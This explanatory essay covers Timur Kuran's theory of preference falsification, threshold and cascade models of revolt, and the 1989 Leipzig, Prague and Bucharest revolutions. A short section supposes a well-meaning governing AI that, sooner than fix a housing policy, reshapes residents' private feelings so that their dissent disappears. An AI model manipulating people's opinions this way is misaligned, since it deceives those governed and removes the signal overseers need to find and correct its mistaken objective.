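# Preference falsification and hidden dissent as an error signal under a governing AI

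## What is preference falsification, and how can hidden dissent be an error signal?

Preference falsification is misrepresenting one's private preferences in public because of perceived social or political pressure. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term in the 1980s and used it to explain why governments that look secure sometimes collapse with almost no warning. People who dislike their government often have good reason to hide it, and this misleads others, including the government, about how much opposition exists. A newer question is what would happen to this hidden opposition if an artificial intelligence governed.

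The best-known example is a greengrocer imagined by the Czech playwright Václav Havel in *The Power of the Powerless* (1978). He manages a shop in communist Czechoslovakia and puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his vegetables. Headquarters delivered the sign with the onions, and he has probably never thought about the unity of the world's workers. He displays it because everyone does and because refusing could bring trouble. In Havel's reading, he is really telling his superiors and possible informers that he is obedient and should be left in peace. He would be ashamed to put that in his window in plain words. The official slogan lets him avoid the shame, because he can always ask what is wrong with workers uniting.

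Havel also describes what would happen to a greengrocer who gave up the slogans, stayed away from sham elections and said what he thought at meetings. He would lose his post and be moved to the warehouse for less pay. He would have no hope of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children might not get into higher education. Most of the people who imposed these penalties would be showing their own loyalty, much as he once did with the sign, and would have no strong feelings about him.

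### Private and public opinion

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models this behaviour formally. A person's private preference is the position he or she would take in a secret ballot, and the public preference is the one he or she conveys to others. People choose what to convey by weighing reputation against integrity. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for holding a known position, which depend on how many others take the same side. Integrity matters because professing what one does not believe causes discomfort. This discomfort grows with the distance between the two preferences, so someone who wants the whole order replaced finds it harder to cheer for it than someone who wants a few reforms. The model leaves out the hope of changing the government, because one person's voice has almost no effect.

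Private opinion is the preferences that people across a society hold, and public opinion is the preferences they express. In everyday speech, people use "public opinion" for both, but Kuran used it only for what people express. The gap is the difference between the two on the same question. When people are holding back opposition to the existing order, the gap consists of hidden dissent. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, a commentary on Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, points out that the gap can be so wide that a policy looks popular while the vast majority of people oppose it.

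People who misstate their preferences usually have to misstate their reasons too. Suppose a factory manager praises a production plan that he privately thinks is hopeless. To sound convincing, he mentions the good figures and leaves out the bad ones, such as the fact that half the machines have stood idle since March. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification, which means misrepresenting what one knows under the same kind of pressure. It may well be the greater loss for a government, since the fact about the machines would have been more useful to the planners than the manager's opinion of the plan.

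Preference falsification means expressing a false preference, whereas silence only withholds a real one, though the two often occur together. In Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), a podcast interview, Kuran describes people who take the side opposite their own in a conversation. His example is Charter 77, a declaration in which Havel and others asked the Czechoslovak state to respect certain human rights. By Kuran's account, millions of citizens, including schoolchildren, wrote to newspapers to condemn the signatories. Friends who admired Havel crossed the street to avoid greeting him. Each such act added to the pressure on people who had not yet done the same, which is how the system could survive with relatively few political prisoners.

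Politeness is harder to separate from preference falsification. A doctor who softens bad news for a dying patient is lying, but she isn't falsifying a preference, because she hides no wish of her own. Kuran describes a closer case, in which a group of friends watch a film because each supposes the others want to. Few of them enjoy it, but they all thank the host warmly. They now believe the group loves films, so the next gathering goes the same way. The stakes are trivial and nobody has threatened anybody, but the mistake repeats because the people who suffer from it say they had a good time.

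In sincere conformity, a person goes along with the majority and also believes what it professes, so their public and private preferences match. An observer can't distinguish a sincere conformist from a falsifier just by watching what they do. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. His action shows that he would rather riot than not, but it doesn't show that he wants a change of government, since he may only have thought it dangerous to stay out.

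Havel's greengrocer is not a clear-cut case of preference falsification, because Havel thinks the slogan's lofty wording helps the man hide from himself why he obeys. If Havel is right, part of a person's private preference may form only once it becomes possible to speak, and a secret ballot held the day before might not have detected it.

Preference falsification does not require a dictatorship. Kuran's examples in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, include the gay man who stays in the closet, the Jew who pretended to be a Christian for fear of the Spanish Inquisition, and the scholar who hides approval of an unfashionable theory. Econlib reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, in which 88 percent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views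 than they did. Because the question was whether they had ever done so, the result suggests that the behaviour is common among these students but does not measure the gap between their private and stated views on any particular issue.

### The error signal and how it fails

When a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room cools to 17, a metal strip inside it bends and closes an electrical contact, which sends current to start the furnace. The three-degree difference is the error, and the bend in the strip, passed on as current, is the error signal. In politics, an error signal is information that shows a governing system, or others who can correct it, that its results differ from what they should be. A government may know that it is failing and prefer to carry on, in which case voters, courts or rival politicians need the information more than the government does.

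Citizens stand to their government somewhat as the strip stands to the furnace. The conditions people live under affect what they privately think, and what they privately think affects what they say:

conditions → private opinion → public opinion

Repression stops people from saying in public what they think in private. If food runs short, people grow angry but don't mention it, so the government doesn't respond. Their anger is still evidence of the shortage, and someone who finds out what they privately think can detect the problem.

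Shaping opinion means changing what people privately think, whether on purpose or as a side effect, and it can break the link between conditions and private opinion. People may then say honestly what they think, yet a problem can go uncorrected because their opinions don't reflect it. Similarly, a candle under a thermostat's temperature-sensing strip keeps the furnace off in a cold room, even though the wiring works. A repairman who checks the strip finds it exactly where it would be in a warm room.

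Rulers have long used both repression and indoctrination. Kuran observed in 1989 that revolutionary regimes invariably adopt the two together, and he suggested that they do so because their leaders remember how fast support for the previous regime crumbled. His model of that year takes private preferences as given, so it covers repression but not indoctrination. In his 1995 book, Kuran argued that when people misrepresent their views, everyone learns less from public discussion, until a new generation sincerely supports the existing order because it has never heard the objections. Repression can thus come to shape private preferences over time, even if nobody planned it.

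Kuran grew up in Turkey, where dissent over the state's religious policy stayed hidden. In the 1960s and 1970s the state controlled religion, and its agencies would not hire women who wore headscarves. Kuran told Hidden Brain that the policy caused wide resentment. Some people saw it building but could not say so, because an objection would have sounded like opposition to Turkey's modernisation. Kuran's own family was secular and did not notice it. As a young man he assumed that education would reduce the number of conservative believers and that there was nothing to worry about. In the interview with Mounk, he traces Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's rise to power at the start of this century to that resentment. He adds that Erdoğan's government then became repressive and gave other people reason to hide their views.

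The Turkish secularists misjudged how people felt about their policy, and a large part of the population never voiced the opinions that would have corrected them. That was a failure even if the secular policy was right. Dissent is evidence about a policy, but it can mislead, since people sometimes hate a policy that serves them well or blame a government for a bad harvest.

The gap between private and public opinion can close in two opposite ways. Suppose 70% of citizens privately oppose a law but only 10% say so. Public opposition may rise to 70%, perhaps because the police stop punishing critics, or because a few bold people speak up and others follow in a cascade. Or private opposition may fall to 10% through schooling, propaganda or forgetting, while the law goes on doing what it did before. In both cases people now say what they believe, but only the first reveals that 70% had found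 something wrong with the law.

A fall in private opposition can be harmless. The government may have amended the law in response, or people may have opposed the law because of a false rumour and then learned the truth. The fall is harmful when opinion shifts although conditions have stayed the same and nobody has learned anything true about them. The size of the gap between private and public opinion does not alone show which of these has happened, so a small gap is poor evidence that a society is well governed.

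Hidden dissent therefore hardly works as an error signal from day to day, because it reaches nobody who could act on it. But millions of people still hold the information, and it can come out through a secret ballot, where there is one, or through sudden mass opposition, as in 1989. A repressive government can delay this, but it does not destroy what people know as long as it leaves private opinion alone.

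### Why a governing AI might need the signal

A governing AI is a hypothetical AI system entrusted with running a society's main institutions, well intentioned but possibly mistaken in its values. Governments now use AI in a far more piecemeal way. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders posted on Schneier on Security in December 2025, gives examples from every branch of government. Private insurers in Medicare, the American public health programme for older people, use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, which affects about thirty million patients. A Colombian judge used AI to help make a ruling in 2023, and a year later an American federal judge began asking it for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. In 2023, Brazilian legislators passed a law written entirely by AI.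 Not long afterwards, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using such tools, and another two fifths were considering it. Schneier and Sanders concluded that people are already governed with the help of AI, but that full government by AI was not close.

Their Medicare example also shows why an AI system's success at its objective is not evidence that people chose a good objective. The agency that runs the programme has begun to pay vendors for using AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. According to the essay, the same technology could just as easily cut the time that patients wait for approval of treatment they need.

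The thermostat has this weakness too. If someone has set it to 30 degrees, it will hold the room at 30 and register no error, and the only sign of trouble will be that the people in the room are sweating and complaining. A governing AI could be in the same position even if it sincerely wanted people to thrive. Suppose an AI in charge of housing measures how well residents are doing by their health, income and commuting time. It moves families into good flats near their jobs, and all three measures improve. But the families have lost the grandparents and neighbours who used to live on their street, which nobody thought to measure. More computing power would not help the AI notice, because nothing has gone wrong by its own standard, and the evidence that the standard left something out is the residents' unhappiness.

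A tyrant may not care about such evidence, but a well-meaning AI presumably would, and it might be much better than any past government at finding it, even among people too cautious to speak. It might also come to see the unhappiness itself as the problem, and find it easier to change how residents feel about their flats than to change where they live. The residents would then have no discontent left to hide, and neither the system nor anyone outside it would have reason to look at the measures again.

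Private dissent is a check on error that has survived even harsh repression. The central question is whether an AI entrusted with governing would remove that check, for itself and everyone else, by reading or shaping what people privately think. The alternatives are that it could not remove the check or would not need it.

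## How can opposition stay hidden and then surface all at once?

A hidden majority can keep quiet for decades because each person's safety depends on what everyone else does. Kuran modeled this dependence mathematically in 1989. In his model, two parties compete over the social order. The governing party wants to keep it as it is (0 on a scale), and the opposition wants to replace it entirely (1). Everyone else has a private preference, x, somewhere on that scale. Someone at 0.1 would like small reforms, and someone at 0.9 would like almost everything changed.

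In public, each of them supports one party or the other. Kuran assumes that nobody finds it worthwhile to state a position in between, because neither party rewards free-thinkers.

### One person's choice

Kuran writes the trade-off between reputation and integrity as a sum. If y is the public preference, the utility of declaring it is

V(y|x) = R(y) + N(y|x)

where R is reputational utility and N is the utility of integrity, which is greatest when y equals x. Part of R is the companionship, help and sense of importance that the supporters of a party give one another. Kuran writes f for the reward that comes from supporting the government and F for the reward that comes from opposing it. Each rises with that side's share of support.

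People must choose before they know how many others will join them, so they rely on an estimate. Let Sᵉ be the share of people they expect to oppose the government openly. The two options are then worth

supporting the government: f(1 − Sᵉ) + N(1 − x)

opposing the government: F(Sᵉ) + N(x)

A person opposes the government when the second sum is larger, which means when

N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − Sᵉ) − F(Sᵉ)

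The left side is the gain in integrity from opposing the government, and it grows with x. The right side is the government's advantage in rewards, and it shrinks as people expect more opposition.

A simple example, with numbers that are not Kuran's, shows how this works. Suppose the government's reward is twice its share of support, the opposition's reward equals its share, and integrity is worth 1 minus the distance between a person's private preference (x) and public preference (y). A woman who wants complete change (x = 1) expects to be the only one. Supporting the government gives her 2 for reputation and 0 for integrity, while opposing it gives her 0 and 1, so she publicly supports it. If she comes to expect that 40% of people will oppose the government, supporting it is worth a total of 1.2 and opposing it 1.4, so she joins the opposition.

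Her threshold, the share of others who must openly oppose the government before she will, is one third. For a man at 0.6 it is 60%, and for someone at 0.3 it is 80%. Kuran calls the curve of this relation the threshold function. For each expected level of opposition, Sᵉ, it gives the private preference, x, at which a person is indifferent between the two sides. With the numbers above, the function is x = 1.5(1 − Sᵉ). It slopes downwards because people with milder complaints will openly oppose the government when they expect more others to do so. When Sᵉ is below a third, the formula gives a value above 1, and nobody openly opposes the government, however much they hate it.

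The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a theory in 1974 in which people consider only their personal rewards and punishments. That assumption removes the integrity term, N, from the inequality, and x drops out with it, so everyone changes sides at the same moment. With N included, the people who sincerely like the government stay with it longest.

### Why a society can have more than one equilibrium

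The threshold function shows who would oppose the government at each expected level of opposition. To find out how many would, Kuran adds the distribution of private preferences. Let g(x) be the share of people whose private preference is above x. If people expect an opposition of Sᵉ, the opposition that actually appears is

S = g(x(Sᵉ))

Kuran weights these shares by influence. A lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but well-placed group can carry out a revolution.

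An equilibrium is a level of open opposition that matches what people expect. Kuran's first example has only one, at zero. If people expect 70% of the population to oppose the government openly, only those with a private preference above 0.5 do so, and they make up 20%. Because this is lower than expected, people lower their estimate and some opponents stop opposing the government openly. This repeats until open opposition reaches zero. It stays there because nobody opposes the government openly when they expect no one else to, even though a fifth of the population is privately closer to the opposition's programme than to the government's.

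Then private opinion moves towards the opposition, perhaps because of an economic downturn, or because people have seen on television how other societies work. Now there are three equilibria, at 0, 0.5 and 0.8, where the share of people expected to come out matches the share who do. The outer two are stable, but the middle one is an unstable tipping point. If people expect 49% to come out, fewer do, and the opposition shrinks to nothing. If they expect 51%, more do, and the opposition grows until it reaches 80%.

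Next, the rewards for supporting the opposition rise. Money from abroad, for example, might let the opposition do more for its supporters, so that people at every level of discontent will speak out when fewer others have done so. The tipping point falls to 0.2, and the upper equilibrium rises to 1. Finally, private opinion shifts again, until 20% of people want complete change. The tipping point falls to 0.15, but open opposition is still zero.

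Kuran measures how explosive such a situation is by its revolutionary potential:

revolutionary potential = (distance to the alternative stable equilibrium − distance to the tipping point) ÷ largest possible shift

The largest possible shift in these cases is 1, from no open opposition to unanimous opposition.

| Society | Open opposition now | Tipping point | Alternative stable equilibrium | Revolutionary potential |
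|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinion leans towards the government | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| Private opinion has moved towards the opposition | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| The opposition can also reward its supporters better | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Private opinion has moved again, and 20% want complete change | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |

In the last society, 20% of people want complete change, and it would take only 15% to tip the country. If that 20% all protested on the same day, everyone else would eventually follow. They stay at home because none of them expects the others to come, and each day without a protest confirms that expectation. They don't know how many others share their view. Someone could show them by publicising how common preference falsification is, which Kuran regards as one of the main tasks of a revolutionary leader.

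Two societies with the same potential can behave very differently. A potential of 0.3 fits the second row, where people must expect half the population to come out before 80% actually do. It would also fit a country where 5% is enough to start the process but only 35% end up joining. That country's government would see trouble much sooner, and the result would not be a revolution by Kuran's definition, which requires a sudden shift of more than 0.5.

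Open opposition can also surge without a jump in expectations. If rewards move far enough in the opposition's favour, the equilibrium at zero disappears and open opposition climbs to 100%, even if nobody has exposed the hidden opposition. This happens only if enough people privately want change. In Kuran's first society, where private opinion leans towards the government, a large shift in rewards raises open opposition only to 5%.

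### Thresholds, one person at a time

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had worked out the logic of thresholds a decade earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. He adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had given people thresholds for leaving a neighbourhood. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling applied similar reasoning to volleyball games, jaywalking and applause, and his main finding was that the same group may have several equilibria.

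Granovetter's example is a hundred people in a square. One of them will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to a person who waits for ninety-nine. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon everyone is rioting. If the second person instead waits to see two rioters, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the crowds differ only in how many rioters one person needs to see before joining.

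At each step, the share of people rioting equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share rioting one step earlier. The riot stops growing when the share rioting stays the same from one step to the next. Kuran's model works the same way, except that people respond to the opposition they expect as well as the opposition they see.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve around an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, though the average threshold had not changed. Macy and Evtushenko later wrote that Granovetter shifted attention from people's average interest in acting together to how that interest is distributed.

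Kuran used a society of ten people to make the same point about political opposition in *Now out of Never* (1991), his paper on the East European revolutions. Suppose their thresholds, in per cent, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a teaching page on Kuran's work, calls such a list a threshold sequence. The first person opposes the government regardless of what others do, so open opposition is 10%. The next two need to see 20% before they join, so they stay silent, as does everyone with a higher threshold. Then the second person is humiliated at a government office one afternoon, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. One open opponent is now enough for her, so she joins and raises open opposition to 20%. That brings in the third person, which makes it 30% and brings in the fourth. This continues until nine of the ten are in open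 opposition, so a change in one person's threshold has raised it from 10% to 90%. The last person holds out because his threshold is 100%, which can't be reached unless he has already joined.

If the third person's threshold had been 30, the same incident would have raised opposition to 20% and no further. A government that knew about the incident but not the third person's threshold could not have predicted the outcome.

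The average threshold is also a poor guide to open opposition. The original ten people have an average threshold of 47. Another group of ten might have one person at 0, eight at 20 and one at 100. Their average is 26, so they are much readier to rebel, but their open opposition is also 10% because nobody else will join after seeing just one dissenter.

### Discontent, calm and hindsight

Kuran tells of a nineteenth-century socialist who saw a friend giving coins to a beggar and cried, "Don't delay the Revolution!" The socialist thought that misery leads to revolt. Kuran calls this a fallacy of composition, because each miserable person still has to decide whether to act while others do nothing. In his model, a rise in private discontent can prepare a society for revolution but can't start one by itself. In the last two rows of the table, more people come to want complete change and the potential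 rises, but no one takes to the streets.

That result depends on the assumption in those examples that even the government's bitterest enemies will not speak first, so making more people equally bitter changes nothing visible. If a few people already oppose the government openly, a rise in private anger may be enough. The woman in the ten-person society joined a dissenter she could already see once she became angry enough, even though she had learned nothing new about anyone else and the penalties for dissent had not changed. A safer conclusion is that the same increase in discontent may do nothing in one country and bring down the government in another.

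The level of open opposition is also a poor guide to how stable a government is. None of the four societies in the table has any open opposition, but their revolutionary potential ranges from 0 to 0.85, so counting protesters would make their governments look equally secure. A government cannot judge its own stability any better than anyone else, and may even harm itself with a popular reform. If it eases repression, dissent becomes less risky, thresholds fall, and people who stayed quiet under harsher treatment may openly oppose it.

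After a revolution, the outcome looks inevitable. People who had kept their grievances secret now have reason to publicise them, and some exaggerate how early they lost faith in the old order. The grievances are often real, and a historian who collects them can easily conclude that the government was bound to fall. But the same grievances would have existed and gone unrecorded if the second person had stayed away from the office that afternoon.

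Kuran adds two psychological reasons for the error. People rely on information that comes to mind easily, and after a revolution they more easily remember the evidence that fits it. They also expect a cause to resemble its effect, so a great upheaval seems to need a great cause, such as an economic transformation, rather than a ruler's misjudgment or a run of coincidences. In experiments, people who know how an event turned out overestimate what they would have foreseen. Training reduces this tendency but does not remove it.

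### Objections to the model

Kuran's model places political opinion on a single line from 0 to 1, where it rarely fits. He replies that people often compress complicated programmes into one dimension, as when they talk of left and right. This is a fair defence when the question is whether to keep the government, but it works less well when the question is what should replace it. A communist and a cleric may both stand at 1 because both want the present order gone, so the model gives them the same preference. Kuran recognises the problem elsewhere in the paper, where he explains that new revolutionary governments fear their own supporters because disparate groups helped them to power. A cascade is therefore good evidence that people reject something, but much weaker evidence of what they would prefer.

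In the 1989 model, everyone also has the same reputational rewards and the same feelings about integrity, so the people who dislike the government most should always openly oppose it first. In Egypt in 2011, moderate liberals and moderate conservatives began the protests, while the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafis, among the government's harshest critics, joined last. A footnote in *Now out of Never* suggests that a high threshold may reflect vulnerability to social pressure as well as a mild private preference. People who hate the government may wait because they have more to fear. The idea of a cascade can then still hold, but knowing what people privately think is not enough to predict when they will act.

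Kuran also assumes that everyone expects the same level of opposition, but a factory worker may know many dissenters and a civil servant none. Granovetter had shown how much such differences can matter. In his example, a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting. He would stay out if he counted everyone equally. But he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of them are rioting, and he gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger. The riot then looks to him like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins. When simulations added friendships to the crowd that had ended with a hundred rioters, keeping everyone's threshold the same, it usually ended with just one.

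Kuran assumes shared expectations as a simplification, to isolate the effect of private preferences. He departs from this assumption for leaders, who he says sense hidden discontent better than others do. He defends the difference by noting that political skill varies among people, much as eyesight does, and that organisations can gather information more easily than individuals.

Later models give beliefs a larger role. In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010), a revolutionary vanguard uses violence to change people's beliefs about the level of anti-government feeling. The same society can have one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) describes computer simulations of Kuran's theory with individual agents, run to find out what makes cascades more or less likely.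 The simulations required a more precise and elaborate version of the theory. Both works keep the central mechanism, but they suggest that what people know about each other deserves as much attention as their private preferences.

### Could anyone see a revolution coming?

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can observe thresholds beforehand. We infer afterward that they were far apart if the country stayed quiet, or close together if opposition suddenly surfaced. Because the explanation fits either outcome, it is hard to test.

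In 1989, Kuran was fairly hopeful that it might soon be possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. He thought researchers had not collected the necessary data partly because no theory had given them a reason to, and he pointed to work on detecting changes in private preferences at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation. He added that announcing that the potential was high might start a revolution, by letting people know how many others agreed with them, or prevent one, by prompting the government to act.

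Two years later, after the East European revolutions, Kuran took a firmer position. *Now out of Never* predicts that revolutions will inevitably continue to surprise the world, and the title of his 1995 paper, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, states the same conclusion. The French sociologist François Chazel finds some merit in the argument because too much remains uncertain, especially whether people will actually mobilise. Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, written during the Arab uprisings that followed the self-immolation of a Tunisian vegetable seller, extends the point to anywhere repression keeps people from openly expressing their political preferences.

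Opposition can be unpredictable in two senses. First, people hide their preferences, so observers lack information. Better methods could reduce this problem, and an AI that was good at reading opinion might reduce it a great deal. Second, tiny differences in thresholds can produce enormous differences in outcome, and this would remain true even if everyone answered pollsters honestly. If a survey found that the second person's threshold was between 10 and 20%, we still couldn't tell whether opposition was about to stay at 10% or reach 90%.

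Chance makes riots even harder to predict. Granovetter imagined a city whose residents had evenly spread thresholds, like those of the hundred people in the square, and where each crowd was a random sample of a hundred residents. About half of such crowds would produce no rioters or just one, because the person needed to start the riot, or the one needed to join next, was not there. An observer who knew every resident's threshold still could not predict what would happen on a given afternoon.

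Someone who could estimate private preferences and what people risk by dissenting might still distinguish the first society in the table from the last, and identify which governments were vulnerable, without knowing when or whether any of them would fall. Similarly, a doctor can tell that a patient's arteries are in a dangerous state without knowing when a heart attack will happen. This kind of knowledge may be enough for correcting a government's mistakes, since the purpose is to find out that something is wrong before the crowd does.

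### The assumption of fixed private preferences

In Kuran's 1989 model, private preferences change only in response to something outside the model, such as an economic crisis or a persuasive leader. Granovetter also takes preferences as given, and says explicitly that he does not ask where they come from.

Assuming that private views stay fixed is reasonable when explaining a sudden revolution, because they probably change little in the few weeks it takes a government to fall. The assumption is harder to justify over decades because, as Kuran later argued, long silence can change what people privately think.

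In the model, revolutionary potential rose from 0 in the table's first society to 0.3 in the second because private opinion shifted towards the opposition. If a government could shift private opinion back without changing any policy, the potential would return to 0 and the tipping point would disappear. Open opposition would be zero both before and after, so nobody watching for public protest could tell that anything had changed.

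## What did the revolutions of 1989 show?

In June 1953 half a million East Germans rose against their government, and Soviet tanks helped crush the revolt. The country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years, according to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997). In the autumn of 1989 protests in Leipzig grew from about a thousand people to more than 300,000 in nine weeks, and the Berlin Wall opened a few days later.

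### Leipzig, September to November

Tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West in the summer of 1989 through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. *October 2, 1989*, a page by Leipzig's Museum in der Runden Ecke, describes how this exodus prompted people who stayed behind to protest openly. In Leipzig they could meet at St Nicholas Church, where a small congregation had prayed for peace every Monday since the early 1980s. On 4 September about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country with free people, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party).

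Gareth Dale (1999), in *The East German Revolution of 1989*, gives these figures for the Mondays that followed:

| Monday | Estimated attendance | Arrests as a share of the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 11 September | 1,000–1,300 | 10% |
| 18 September | 2,300 | 8% |
| 25 September | 5,000–6,000 | 0.11% |
| 2 October | 15,000–30,000 | 0.09% |
| 9 October | 70,000–100,000 | 0 |

The arrest rate fell partly because the crowd outgrew the police, but also because the police eased off while the demonstration was still small enough to break up. On these figures, they arrested nearly 200 people on 18 September and about half a dozen a week later. The next crowd was several times larger.

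The government still tried to suppress the protests, though. On 2 October the police used truncheons, dogs and water cannon against demonstrators. Over the next six days, as the state celebrated its fortieth anniversary, they made up to 5,000 arrests around the country.

Many people in Leipzig expected a massacre on 9 October. A militia commander had written in the local paper that his men would stop the protests, with weapons if necessary. Parents heard they should collect their children early from kindergarten, and there were rumours that hospitals had stocked extra blood plasma. About 8,000 police, soldiers and other forces stood ready, many with live ammunition. At least 70,000 people marched anyway, and the forces withdrew.

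Nobody had decided in advance that they would. The party leader, Erich Honecker, apparently wanted tanks. According to one general, colleagues talked him out of it by pointing out that many of the young men in the crowd had learned to fight tanks during military service. The local party chiefs, who had orders to suppress the march by any means, asked Berlin for more specific instructions and got evasive answers. They told their forces to hold back and circulated an appeal for calm that several prominent citizens had drafted.

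The militia was also losing cohesion. Its members were factory workers who had expected party officials to stand beside them, but none came. They saw people much like themselves across the street, shouting "We are the people!", and many found that they agreed. The marchers also chanted "No violence!" and gave nobody a pretext to shoot. Even so, Dale thinks one nervous officer could have started a massacre.

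The following Monday, 120,000 people demonstrated, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. Honecker fell from power two days later, and Egon Krenz succeeded him. On 23 October an estimated 250,000 people marched, many of them protesting against Krenz's appointment, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. More than 300,000 demonstrated on 6 November.

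The Wall opened on 9 November by mistake. Günter Schabowski, a member of the party leadership, told a press conference that new travel rules applied at once, which was not the plan. Later that evening a trusted West German newsreader announced that the gates were wide open. They weren't, but East Berliners watching West German television believed it and went to the crossings in such numbers that the guards let them through. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, who tells this story in The New York Review of Books (2009), considers the false report part of the cause.

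### Prague and Bucharest

Another false report helped to start the revolution in Czechoslovakia. After police attacked a student demonstration in Prague on 17 November, Radio Free Europe announced that a student named Martin Šmíd had died. He was alive, but by the time he came home the next evening, the story was drawing more people into the first crowds. Havel and other dissidents quickly founded Civic Forum, a general strike followed, and 300,000 people stood in Wenceslas Square shaking their keys. Many of them had come out because of the false report, but their anger at the government was real.

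In Romania, the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's party unanimously re-elected him in November. In December his forces shot protesters in Timișoara, and on the 21st he addressed a rally in Bucharest that officials had assembled to cheer him. Some people booed while state television was broadcasting live. He fled by helicopter the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. More than a thousand people died in the Romanian revolution, so not every cascade that year was as peaceful as the one in Leipzig.

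### Who saw it coming?

East Germany's Stasi, the most extensive domestic intelligence service in the world, was watching Leipzig and estimated that the city had only a few hundred activists. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who was in East Berlin that autumn, recalls having no inkling that the regime was in trouble. One Free Korea's *Daniel Drezner, on the fall of the Berlin Wall* (2014) reproduces the passage.

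The Stasi may well have counted the activists correctly, but activists were people who already opposed the government openly, and they had little to do with the size of the crowds. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp with Voss and Gern, reports that no group organised the gathering of 9 October. Their surveys suggested that opposition groups did very little to get other people to protest. Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, had the impression at the time that oppositionists were more likely than others to attend, but defers to the survey. An agency could therefore know every dissident by name and still miss the people who made up the crowds.

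On the day the Wall opened, the Soviet leadership did not discuss Germany at all, and instead heard a panicky report about secession in the Baltic republics. In the West, East Germany had a reputation as the Soviet-bloc country where change was least likely to come from the streets, according to a summary from the American Foreign Policy Council. Few West Germans expected reunification soon either. In the polls collected by Scheuch in *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, only 23% of them said in 1989 that division would absolutely or probably end in the foreseeable future, up from 7% in 1983.

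The best evidence about the participants themselves comes from a survey of East Germans that the Allensbach Institute conducted between 17 February and 15 March 1990. At Kuran's request, the institute asked whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. *Now out of Never* reports that 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. People usually overestimate what they foresaw, so the true share who were surprised was probably higher.

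The surprise of 1989 fits Kuran's theory, but it doesn't prove that people had been hiding their opposition. The revolutions would have been just as surprising if people had turned against their governments only that October, or if they had always disliked them openly and the governments had suddenly lost the will to resist.

### What people learned from the size of the crowd

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, proposed a different mechanism after studying 42 Monday demonstrations held in Leipzig in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. Lohmann combined turnout figures with newspaper reports, participants' diaries, opinion polls and election results.

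In Kuran's model, a growing crowd mainly changes the rewards and penalties for speaking out, so people who already wanted change become willing to say so. In Lohmann's, people are also unsure how bad the government is. A nurse may know that her own hospital lacks medicine without knowing whether others do. If far more people protest than she expected, and they risk their jobs to do it, she can infer that their experience has been as bad as hers or worse. The risk makes the protest informative, because people will complain about almost anything when it is safe to do so.

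The size of a crowd matters only relative to what people expected. Five thousand protesters when everyone expected five hundred may do more damage to a government than fifty thousand who were expected. Who the protesters are also matters. Onlookers learn little from committed extremists, who would march against almost any government, but a crowd of moderates suggests that something is badly wrong.

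If this is right, the Leipzig crowds partly created the opposition they seemed to reveal. Someone mildly discontented in August could sincerely have come to reject the government by November, after learning how many others had reason to. The demonstrations would then have been a fuller error signal than Kuran's model allows, because they brought together scattered evidence about how the country was being run as well as evidence about how many people were unhappy.

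The march of 9 October is hard to explain in terms of safety. Lohmann judged from diaries and other accounts that the expected risk of taking part was highest for this demonstration, and Dale quotes her as treating it as the one where a massacre was a real possibility. In a later survey, 88% of respondents recalled thinking it probable or highly probable that the security forces would injure them if they demonstrated in those weeks. Yet turnout on 9 October was about four times that of the previous Monday.

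Kuran could answer that they also expected a larger crowd, which would offset the danger. Lohmann's account explains this more easily, because the beatings of early October gave people new information about the government. Dale's interviews with workers suggest that criticism grew sharply after reports of police brutality. Oddly, in Lohmann's formal model people learn from turnout but not from how the police behave.

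Lohmann also argued that even a massacre would have killed at most a few hundred out of tens of thousands, so the risk to any one marcher was low. Dale is not convinced that this explains why people went. By most testimony, marchers decided in groups, at work or among friends, and grew braver once they were there. One young woman described friends crying and wanting to leave before they agreed to stand their ground together.

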